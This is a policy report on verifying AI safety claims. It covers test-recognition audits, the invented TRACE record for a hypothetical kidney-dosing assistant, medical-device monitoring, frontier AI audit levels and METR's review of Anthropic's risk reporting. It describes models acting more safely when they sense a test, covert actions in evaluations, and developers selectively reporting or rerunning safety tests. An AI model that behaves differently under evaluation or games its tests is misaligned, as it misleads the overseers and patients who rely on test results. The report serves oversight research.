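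- In tests, the rate is 20% of 4, or 0.8 in 1,000.
- In real use, the rate is 90% of 4, or 3.6 in 1,000.

The maker would appear to meet its limit of 1 in 1,000, while patients faced more than three times that limit. The gap is the product of two differences:

(80% − 10%) × (0 − 4) = −2.8 in 1,000

Test recognition can make a model's test results differ from its behavior in real use only if the model can tell the two settings apart and behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Studies of test recognition have mostly measured how well models can tell the settings apart. Nobody knows how much a product like the one being tested would change its behavior, so the maker would have to directly measure the difference between its behavior in tests and in real use.

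### The evaluation differential

In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues gave this gap a name and proposed a procedure for measuring it. The evaluation differential is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions that resemble real use:

ED = P(test) − P(deployment)

Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model might have a large one for covert actions and none for arithmetic. A negative value for a harmful behaviour means the test makes the model look safer than it is. The definition does not depend on why the gap exists. The UK AI Security Institute found that measured sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question, and a model could show this gap without recognising that it was being tested. For example, "Can I take two tablets tonight?" and "I'm taking two tablets tonight" may get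 different answers, and a test containing only questions would not detect the difference.

An average safety score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in test-like and realistic conversations, no matter how many runs it includes. Suppose one model is always safe in test-like conversations and never safe in realistic ones, while another is safe half the time in both. If the test uses equal numbers of each kind, both models score 50%.

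To estimate how differently a model behaves in tests and outside them, an auditor gives the same version of the model the same tasks twice, framed once as in the original test and once as in ordinary use. The same grader marks both sets, because stricter grading of one set would look like a difference in the model's behaviour. People who don't know which set each conversation came from then try to sort them, to identify cues that reveal the test. Finally, the auditor removes the suspected cues one at a time to see which ones affect the model's behaviour.

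Detecting a difference in the rate of a rare harm takes many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.8 and 3.6 per 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor needs roughly 4,400 independent conversations in each group.

The procedure is called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). The table shows an example TRACE record for the medicines assistant, with invented entries.

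| Part of the record | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Original claim, word for word | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 kidney patients get an unsafe dose" |
| Behaviour and marking rule | An unsafe dose anywhere in the conversation; same grader for both sets |
| Test-like conditions | 5,000 new kidney cases, written by pharmacists |
| Deployment-like conditions | The same 5,000 cases, rewritten to match real patients' messages, with typing errors and other topics mixed in |
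| Provenance | Model version, dates, settings, tools, number of queries, excluded cases |
| Result | 4 unsafe doses in the test set, 18 in the other. Difference −2.8 in 1,000 (95% interval −4.6 to −1.0) |
| Other evidence | The model mentioned a test in 2% of test conversations. No access to its internal activity |
| Cues | With the tidy list of medicines removed, most of the gap disappears |
| Coverage | All the test cases replayed |
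| Narrowed claim | "Under test conditions, about 0.8 in 1,000. The claim for real use is withdrawn" |

Four failures in 5,000 would not quite prove the original claim even for test conditions, because the 95% upper limit is about 1.8 in 1,000. The replay matters more because its best estimate of the failure rate in real use is well above the maker's limit.

The proposal also includes a standardised version of the differential, which divides the gap by the typical spread of the scores so that different behaviours can be compared. This version would mislead badly here. It comes to about −0.06, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, yet the rate of a potentially fatal error has more than quadrupled. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting both versions and treat the plain difference as the main figure for policy. For rare and severe harms, a regulator could ignore the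 standardised version.

### Narrowing a claim

How much of a claim survives depends on what it asserts as well as on the size of the gap.

| Claim about the assistant | What the audit finds | What is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "It can detect kidney failure from a passing remark" | It did so in the test | It stands, for the conditions tested. It says nothing about how often this happens in use |
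| "It asks a useful follow-up question 92% of the time" | It does so less often in realistic conversations | A weaker claim, such as "at most 92% in use" |
| "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe doses" | The estimate for real use is above the limit | Nothing for real use; the result holds only under test conditions |
| Any of these | Nobody can build a realistic version of the task, or the estimate is too noisy | The claim counts as weakened, and the record states what evidence would settle it |

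For OpenAI and Apollo's work on covert actions, the narrowed claim is that training reduced such actions under the reported test conditions. Whether it also reduced them in deployment is unknown, because suppressing a model's thoughts about testing does not reproduce real use. The evidence about deployment is weaker still for the destructive-coding result. Anthropic measured whether the model recognized it was being tested, but Vishwarupe and colleagues found no matching measurement of its behavior in realistic conditions. They would suspend any claim about deployment until someone takes that measurement.

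The TRACE study used public reports and did not run any models. Nobody has carried out a full TRACE audit with a leading developer, so its cost and reliability are unknown. A developer could train a model on the known cues and get a small differential, while other cues still affected the model. It could also keep rewording its claim until a version passed, so the record shows the original claim beside the narrowed one.

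### Who decides what "deployment" means

The audit depends on the deployment-like conversations, and a developer who writes them can make the measured gap almost disappear. Suppose the developer's own staff write the "realistic" messages for the assistant, in complete sentences and with the kidney disease clearly stated, and the model suspects a test in 70% of them. The audit would then estimate the rate in real use at 30% of 4 in 1,000, or 1.2 in 1,000, when the true rate is 3.6 in 1,000. This can happen without any cheating, because people who write test cases for a living tend to write messages that read like test cases.

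Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that the audit could become "compliance theatre" if the developer alone defines deployment. They call for definitions that others can contest, several definitions where use varies widely, and independent auditors. Their blind readers would also help, but only partly, because a model may notice cues that people miss.

Real conversations are a better starting point for tests than invented ones. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the final reply and having the new model write its own. But Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model in the conversation. Even after they regenerated up to nine of the final messages, the original model's identity still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as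 the one being tested.

The maker of a new product has no real conversations to start from. It could use questions that patients have already sent to pharmacies, with their permission, and the regulator could choose the sample. If an earlier version is on sale, the regulator could ask for a random sample of its logs. This would prevent the maker from making the most important choice, which is what goes into the sample, at little extra cost. The maker would still have to protect patients' privacy.

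### Complaints, reports and corrective action

Once a device is on sale, its maker must collect evidence from its use. Suppose a woman writes to the maker that the assistant told her father, who is on dialysis, to take the standard dose, and that he spent three days in hospital. Under ISO 13485, the maker must record the complaint, decide whether to investigate, and justify any decision not to.

US rules also require the maker to tell the FDA, normally within 30 calendar days, if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same applies to a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act urgently to prevent a serious risk to public health. Hospitals and nursing homes must also report deaths and serious injuries, while patients and individual doctors can report voluntarily.

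The maker then takes corrective action. It looks for the cause, removes it, and checks that the fix works and causes no new harm. For the assistant, the maker would retrieve the father's conversation and the configuration in use that day, and repeat the conversation many times. It should then search its logs for similar patients who never complained, and add the father's wording to its kidney test. If the fault affects a product already in use, the maker may have to recall it. For software, a recall often means an update and a warning to users.

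Such reports are useful warnings but poor measurements. In February 2026 Reuters described reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Before its maker added AI in 2021, the agency had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The company that now owns the product said no credible evidence linked the AI to injuries. The reports can't settle the matter, because they don't show how many operations used the system, and an injury during surgery may have nothing to do with the software.

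### Recalls and missing clinical validation

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalled products had often gone on sale without clinical validation.

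The early recalls suggest that use quickly exposed faults that testing before sale had missed. However, many of these devices were only a few years old, too new to have had later recalls, which raises the share of early ones. The link between recalls and missing validation is also only an association, and may partly reflect the kinds of devices that makers can sell without clinical studies, or the companies that sell them.

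Gaps in validation are common even among products that have not been recalled. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%) and randomised trials for only 22. Some makers may have given the FDA evidence that they never published. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most such devices, like UpDoc, reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which often requires no clinical study.

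If the US health department is right that no authorised device is generative, none of these figures concerns a language model. They show what device regulation achieves with products that are much easier to test than language models. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA acknowledged in 2025 that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions.

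### Testing with patients before release

Innolitics lists five approaches to the clinical confirmation that would follow the FDA's benchmark tests. Both rigour and patients' exposure to the device increase down the list. Each approach has a limitation when applied to the medicines assistant.

| Approach | What happens | Limit for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device answers questions that real patients sent in the past | Those patients can't answer its question about kidney disease |
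| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, but nobody acts on its output | Patients never see its questions, so they can't answer them either |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Actors may describe their illness more clearly than patients do |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | They can't spot kidney failure that the case leaves out |
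| Prospective study | Patients use the device under a study plan | A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 calls for thousands of patients |

Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment use messages from real patients, which contain few signs of a test. The FDA may not have had this advantage in mind, but a regulator could use the messages for the deployment side of a TRACE audit. They work best for the assistant's first reply, because the rest of the conversation depends on how the patient responds to it.

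Lenz points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which makers of other devices already use. The agency has not settled how large the studies should be, but it says that not every device would need a prospective study.

### More uncertainty before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most contested idea, which the FDA is considering, is "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if these studies leave doubts, and to rely more on monitoring after release. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible forms of monitoring. The maker could periodically repeat its benchmark tests against thresholds set in advance, clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could look for drift, meaning a gradual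 decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

Innolitics argues for the trade. A study before release tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, whereas monitoring continues as long as the product is on sale and can catch failures nobody predicted. The recall figures support part of this argument, since many faults appeared only in use. Patients may also benefit from getting a useful product sooner, particularly those with no pharmacist to ask. Kellie Owens, the medical ethicist, told MedTech Dive that she was pleased with the focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose.

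Makers also have a commercial interest in trading evidence before release for monitoring afterward. Innolitics warns that the cost of this early evidence can bankrupt a company, and describes the trade as turning an upfront investment into a running cost. A maker could then pay for its evidence out of sales instead of raising the money first. Innolitics would gain too, because such makers are its clients. Its argument may still be right, but the FDA would end up with more evidence, as Innolitics predicts, only if the monitoring takes place and works.

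The FDA's TEMPO pilot exempts companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

### Harms that monitoring would miss

Suppose the FDA accepts the trade for the medicines assistant, whose true rate of unsafe doses for kidney patients is 3.6 in 1,000. The problem would be hard to detect with any form of monitoring.

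Repeating benchmarks after release would use the same kind of test that produced the misleading result before release. If the model behaves more safely when it detects signs of a test, it will keep passing. Drift detection looks for changes, so it would miss a failure rate that was too high from the first day.

Clinicians who read real conversations avoid both problems, but they would be looking for something very rare. If the assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, 1,000 of them with kidney patients, it gives about 25 unsafe doses a week. Pharmacists who read 1,000 random conversations a week, out of 700,000, would find one unsafe dose about every 28 weeks. By then about 700 patients would have received one. The pharmacists could find unsafe doses much faster by reading only conversations that mention kidneys or dialysis. But the patients in most danger may be those who never mention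 their illness, and the standard dose looks correct to a reader who doesn't know about it.

Complaints might not supply the missing evidence. A patient who becomes confused or faints after an overdose may blame their kidney disease, and so may their doctor. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported less than 1% of device problems to the FDA and were less likely to report the more serious ones. The study is old, and Congress has since made more reports compulsory. But the study covered professionals working with equipment they could see, and a patient alone at home with a chatbot is probably less likely to report a problem.

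Even perfect monitoring finds a harm only after someone has suffered it. That may be acceptable for a confusing answer or an unnecessary trip to the pharmacy, because such harms are common, quickly noticed and correctable. It is harder to justify for an overdose in a patient with kidney failure, which can kill, and the patients exposed to the extra uncertainty have not agreed to take part in a study.

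### Who would do the monitoring

Allowing early release in exchange for later evidence also depends on someone enforcing the requirement for that evidence, because a company already selling its product has little reason to hurry. The history of medicines suggests caution. The FDA approves some drugs early on condition that the company completes a confirmatory trial. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials, and about a third of those incomplete trials were past their planned completion date.

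Lenz notes that the FDA's guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of medical devices has suggested accepting weaker evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards, but that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. She adds that the FDA may need new legal powers for some of the monitoring it is now considering. If it cannot stop sales when a maker fails to monitor, it should not accept weaker evidence before sale.

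Industry groups have resisted broad new duties. In response to an earlier FDA request for comment on monitoring AI devices, the trade association AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could undermine both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed prefers to match monitoring to risk, which is reasonable for a low-risk product. But if the FDA relaxed its demands before release and left monitoring as it is, makers would face fewer requirements while patients would not get the stronger monitoring meant to make up for them. Some proposals go further, such as a petition to exempt certain radiology software from the requirement to notify the FDA before sale, to which the National Center for Health Research responds in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices*.

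The agency has also asked how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, Arnold & Porter reports. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but told MedTech Dive that in her experience "that's not always happening". The American Hospital Association warns against overly burdensome monitoring and points to disparities among hospitals, according to 24x7, a trade magazine. Large academic centres may have staff to check an AI tool, but a small rural hospital may have none. When a patient uses the medicines assistant at home, no hospital is there to check it, so the maker would be monitoring its own product.

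For a product like this, a supervised start would be safer than the trade. The maker could first offer the assistant through kidney clinics, where staff already know who has kidney failure. A pharmacist would check every dose against the patient's medical record before the patient saw it, catching overdoses that transcripts and complaints would miss. Checking 3,000 patients at five minutes each would take 250 hours. If the pharmacists found no unsafe dose, the maker would have evidence from real use for its claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, without exposing anyone to an unchecked answer. The evidence would apply only to that version of the assistant and to patients whose clinic already knows about their kidney disease, so it would not cover people who are undiagnosed.

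## Inspection by outsiders

The maker of the medicines assistant writes, selects and stores almost every record described so far. A regulator can check whether the parts of the file agree, but cannot tell from the file alone whether anything is missing.

Suppose the maker has 200 folders of results, one for each test, including four failed kidney tests that it never reported to the regulator. An auditor who opens 20 folders at random has about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four. If the maker deletes those four beforehand, the auditor can open all 196 remaining folders and find nothing wrong. To learn about the missing tests, the auditor needs a source that the maker does not control, such as the foundation model supplier's bills or an engineer who remembers the failures.

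### How inspectors check device makers

In the United States, FDA inspectors can enter a device maker's premises at reasonable times and read and copy the records that device rules require. The inspector chooses what to look at. For the medicines assistant, an inspector might pick a complaint about an overdose, ask for the conversation, and trace it to the hazard, the test and the person who approved the release. If the maker refuses entry, US law treats the device as adulterated, which makes it illegal to sell.

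In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies do much of the inspection of medical device makers. National authorities designate and supervise these bodies. Makers of most devices above the lowest risk class need a notified body's certificate before selling them. The notified body must then audit the maker at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years.

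The unannounced visits are partly a response to a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel until the French regulator stopped sales in 2010. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had announced its visits in advance and had not examined the company's business records. A patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the switch.

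For an AI developer, records of computing power could serve the same purpose as those invoices, because training or testing an undisclosed model uses processors that somebody has to pay for.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors, under public oversight, examine the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

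| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | The company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| 2. Moderate (months) | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and of decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff do not follow |
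| 3. High (years) | All models, training data, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
| 4. Very high (continuous) | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

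If a company reports only the best of five runs of a safety test, a level 1 auditor would probably miss this, having only the company's word for the number of runs. A level 2 auditor could find the other four in the test logs, provided they are in the sample. A level 3 auditor could also compare the logs with records of computing use, so the company would have to falsify both to hide the other runs. The extra checks at level 4 guard against a company willing to do that.

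Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can be misleading on its own. A developer might sell a well-protected model while its staff use a riskier one internally. It might also put safeguards on its public service but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them and run the model without those safeguards.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They recommend level 1 for all developers near the frontier, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would get more work if developers followed this advice. That is a reason for some caution about the recommendations, but less so about the list of what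 each level cannot detect, since admitting those limits does not help sell audits.

The proposal does not cover companies that build on someone else's model, such as the maker of the medicines assistant. According to the proposal, however, an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The hardest problem is completeness, because an auditor would have to show that no employee has carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or taken a few seconds to disable a safety feature.

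Proposals for outside inspection include paying rewards to whistleblowers and accounting for all of a company's computing power. The accounting works best for detecting large projects. If an auditor can account for 99% of a leading developer's computing power, the other 1% is probably too little to train a rival to its best model, but more than enough to rerun a safety test until the model passes or to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

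Secrecy is another obstacle, since the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty when they count warheads without being allowed to learn how the weapons work. A company can vet the auditors and show each of them only part of its secret information. It could also use cryptographic proofs, but these are still too slow for the largest models.

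Auditors at these levels would also have to notice changes as they happen. They could work inside the company all year, as US inspectors do at nuclear power plants and the largest banks. Brundage and colleagues also mention data diodes, which let a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre but no commands in.

### Findings that expire

An audit can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and lapse if any of them changes. A finding about the medicines assistant might read: "Version 3.2 gave no unsafe dose in 3,000 new kidney cases. This finding lapses if the configuration's fingerprint changes, if the supplier updates the foundation model, or if a nightly test confirms a rise in unsafe doses."

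How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as who can block a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

It is difficult to decide which changes should invalidate a finding, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on this. If every edit does, a company that edits its system's instructions every two weeks will never have a valid audit when each audit takes three weeks. If the company decides which edits are important, it can misjudge them, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it expected the effects of its GPT-4o update to be subtle.

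A partial solution is to tie each finding only to the parts it depends on, so that most findings would still apply if one medicine got a new dose range. The regulator would also need to learn of the change from someone other than the maker, or at least receive the new fingerprint automatically.

### Auditors on the company's own staff

Large companies in other industries employ internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board rather than to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI developer could do the same, and sorts the evidence the auditors need into four kinds. The last column of the table applies each kind to the invented kidney test.

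| Kind of evidence | Examples | For the kidney test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, organisation charts, rules for oversight | The policy that lets a pharmacist block a release |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls | The signed test plan |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, internal test results | The engineer's account of why the first run failed |
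| Technical | Model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, code | The test server's own list of runs |

Different kinds of evidence are most useful together. For example, a policy might give a pharmacist a veto, while interviews show that managers announce the launch date before the pharmacist has seen any results.

Internal auditors could review the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about the model to go out of date fastest and findings about decision-making to last longest. They cite 2024 figures showing that leading developers released a major model about every 110 days. At that pace, an auditor who visits once a year would find about three new models each time.

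An internal team has practical advantages over outsiders because it works at the company all year and does not have to take secrets out of the building. The company can also put its own chief auditor in charge of outside specialists, which Gomez and colleagues consider the most flexible arrangement. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board.

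But the board may want the launch as much as the managers do. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself. A regulator could ask to read the audit reports, as FDA inspectors can now do at device makers. Internal auditors might then write more cautiously, so the regulator would do better to check whether the company fixed the problems they found than to punish it for having them.

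### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

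In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

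For a review in 2025, Anthropic showed METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report and answered further questions. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level 1 audits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Outside reviewers can also find that a report's argument is weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR criticised a survey about the use of models for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

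Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less material for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their terms, agreed before the October announcement, allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic did neither.

### The claim that METR corrected

METR's deepest investigation so far was into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve much faster than expected has less time to test them and prepare safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

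Anthropic gave METR data on its use of computing power, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The investigation took about as long as a level 2 audit and used similar methods, but it covered only one question.

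In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the version it kept private, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

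The difference matters, though it looks small, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

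A reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was safely below the threshold. The published sentence may have been literally true, but the public version did not show how close the private estimate was to the threshold. METR found the discrepancy just by comparing the two versions. A regulator could require this comparison for every risk report, and it would take very little work.

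On 5 November, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so the timing does not prove that METR's report changed the company's mind.

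METR's estimate is uncertain too. Its main calculation, based on benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's staff had also seen evidence they could not publish, so their judgement is hard for outsiders to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

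The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues had none, although Anthropic could have vetoed it, while the November report had many because METR had seen far more secrets. The November report lets the public rely partly on METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR was not defending its own product. But a regulator would want to read the missing evidence, and Anthropic's wish to keep it from competitors is no reason to withhold it from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

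### What regulators can demand

Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full report. Elsewhere, regulators' powers vary widely.

| Regime | Documents | Testing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, United States | FDA inspectors can read and copy required records | Inspectors can take samples | The FDA can order a recall if a device could cause serious harm or death |
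| General-purpose models, EU | The AI Office can demand documents | It can run its own evaluations | It can request changes and fine a company that does not comply |
| Most capable models, California | Developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents | The law does not give a state agency the job of testing models | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
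| General-purpose models, UK | No specific power | Government testers need the company's agreement | No specific power |

The EU's powers are the strongest of the three that apply to general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

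The AI Office could demand every record of a particular test, but it would struggle to demand records of a test it had never heard of. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, where they would be more likely to hear about such tests.

California relies more on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, the state's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise. The law requires them to publish evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

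California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which gives the state a source of information that developers do not control.

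Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, but no legal right to access a model. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. There may have been a good reason, but the institute had no power to require access.

The previous British government hoped that a private market would do much of the checking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, but described independent firms as a relatively small part of the market. More firms would help a developer that wants an audit, but not a regulator when a developer declines to answer its questions.

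None of these regimes would let one regulator examine all the evidence about the medicines assistant. In the EU, a notified body could examine the maker's file, and the AI Office could question the foundation model's supplier. If the assistant began to overlook dialysis after an update, each body would have only part of the explanation. They would need a way to share what they knew without revealing the supplier's secrets to the maker.

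### Objections to outside audits

The most familiar objection is that auditors will hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them. Financial auditors missed or tolerated serious fraud at Enron and Wirecard, and their profession's rules now treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%. A specialist AI auditor could find this difficult because there are few leading developers.

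An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are paid can make their reports more accurate. Some factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, as usual. For others, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reported that the assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the change in payment alone may not explain the results.

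AI auditors could get their fees from a levy on developers, from insurers or from a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues list these options without choosing one, because evidence about them is limited. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It still depends on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its criticism, just as one that fears losing fees would. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

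Audits can also turn into box-ticking. If auditors check for a signed test plan, every company will have one, whether or not anyone follows it. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an investigation when they find something odd. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors, for example by having a second team repeat an audit with the same access. An auditor could test the medicines assistant on 3,000 kidney cases that its maker has never seen, which would be much harder to prepare for than a request for documents.

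Qualified outside evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable models. METR's November assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks. If 300 specialists each worked 45 weeks a year, they could complete about 500 such assessments a year. That might be enough to keep up with the leading developers, but not with every product built on their models. The shortage already weakens the EU's code, which requires outside evaluations only if the developer can find qualified assessors.

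Accounting firms, security testers and university researchers could do parts of this work under a specialist's direction. Most audits of products such as the medicines assistant would need more pharmacists than AI researchers. A regulator could also save its scarcest experts for the claims where an error would do the most harm.

Companies reasonably worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or lose them to hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

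Auditors can reduce the risk of leaking a company's secrets by working on its premises and computers. But the company could then watch what they open and prepare its answers. It would be safer for the company to protect the data while someone else holds the log of what the auditors read.

The objection that audits are premature is harder to answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, fears that people are talking of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. She also argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they cannot see the basis for the judgements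 they rely on, which is a strong argument against heavy redaction.

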